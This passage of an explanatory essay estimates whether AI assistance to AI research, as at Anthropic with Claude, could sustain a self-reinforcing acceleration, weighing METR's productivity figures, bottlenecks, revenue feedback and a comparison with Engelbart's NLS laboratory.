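The highest estimate would reverse the conclusion, but the fourfold productivity gain is almost certainly too high. A twofold gain, the upper end of METR's survey, would lower the ratio in the main calculation to 0.28. The economists also point out that a gain in staff productivity raises total research effort by less, because staff supply only part of that effort. If they supply a third, a fourfold gain gives a ratio of 0.19. In a note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

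An average over more than a year could also hide a recent change. Staff at Anthropic reported gaining twice as much from the best internal model as from Mythos 5. If that is right, and the return to research is still 1, the gain ratio between those two models would exceed 1 as long as the newer one was less than 4.5 points ahead on the index. If people supply a third of research effort, the lead would have to be under 1.5 points. Anthropic hasn't published the scores.

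Naam is more sceptical than Cunningham and colleagues. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, which corresponds to a gain ratio of 0.1 to 0.2. At those ratios, feedback multiplies progress from other sources by 1.1 to 1.25, compared with 2.3 at a ratio of 0.56. His estimate is consistent with the adjusted calculation, which gave a ratio of 0.19.

However, Naam wrote before METR's assessment, and he argued partly from the lack of visible acceleration. If AI has raised Anthropic's pace by 70%, a ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 looks too low, unless much of the gain came from spending far more on running AI agents, which is an outside input, like hiring more people. Forecasters have also tended to underestimate the speed-up. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

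### Loops that stall and loops that widen

Even a gain ratio above 1 might not last. Suppose a model needs two kinds of computation that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. However efficient that one becomes, the total cost can fall by at most half. A chip's capacity also limits gains. If a program already uses 50% of it, research can at most double the program's speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until there is an advance in whatever AI can't yet improve.

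The acceleration might also stay narrow. AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, programming and making training more efficient. Those abilities alone could let AI speed up its own development, without making it equally better at running a business or treating patients. METR's finding applies to well-defined tasks, where a narrow acceleration would appear first.

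A better model can bring in more revenue, which the company can spend on chips and data for the next one, just as orders from gunmakers once paid for better machine tools. The revenue of AI companies has roughly tripled each year, although investors still provide much of what they spend. This feedback can work without AI doing any research, but it depends on power stations, chip factories and permission to build. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

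### Engelbart's programmers and researchers on chips

Anthropic's staff resemble Engelbart's more than they resemble Yudkowsky's hypothetical researchers, who run on chips and so do everything faster when the chips improve. Engelbart's programmers used each version of NLS to write the next, and Anthropic's use Claude to build the next Claude. In both cases people decide what to work on, judge the results and wait for machines that others have made. Claude apparently still doesn't change the speed of most of Anthropic's research.

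Calling this arrangement recursive self-improvement does not show how much of the work is automated. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term even for cases in which people do almost all the work, a definition that also covers Engelbart's laboratory.

Two differences from Engelbart's laboratory matter more. First, METR estimates that the pace of the whole company rose 1.9-fold, while Engelbart's tools did not clearly speed up his team's work. Second, every version of NLS helped with the same part of the job, handling text, and no improvement would have let it design an experiment. Claude has taken on new parts of the job as it improved, from lines of code to whole files and then to projects that people supervise only in outline. By Anthropic's count, the share of research that Claude leads rose from 1% to 26% in five months. Under Amdahl's law, the overall speedup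 from a tool is limited by the share of the work it helps with, so the limit rises as that share grows.
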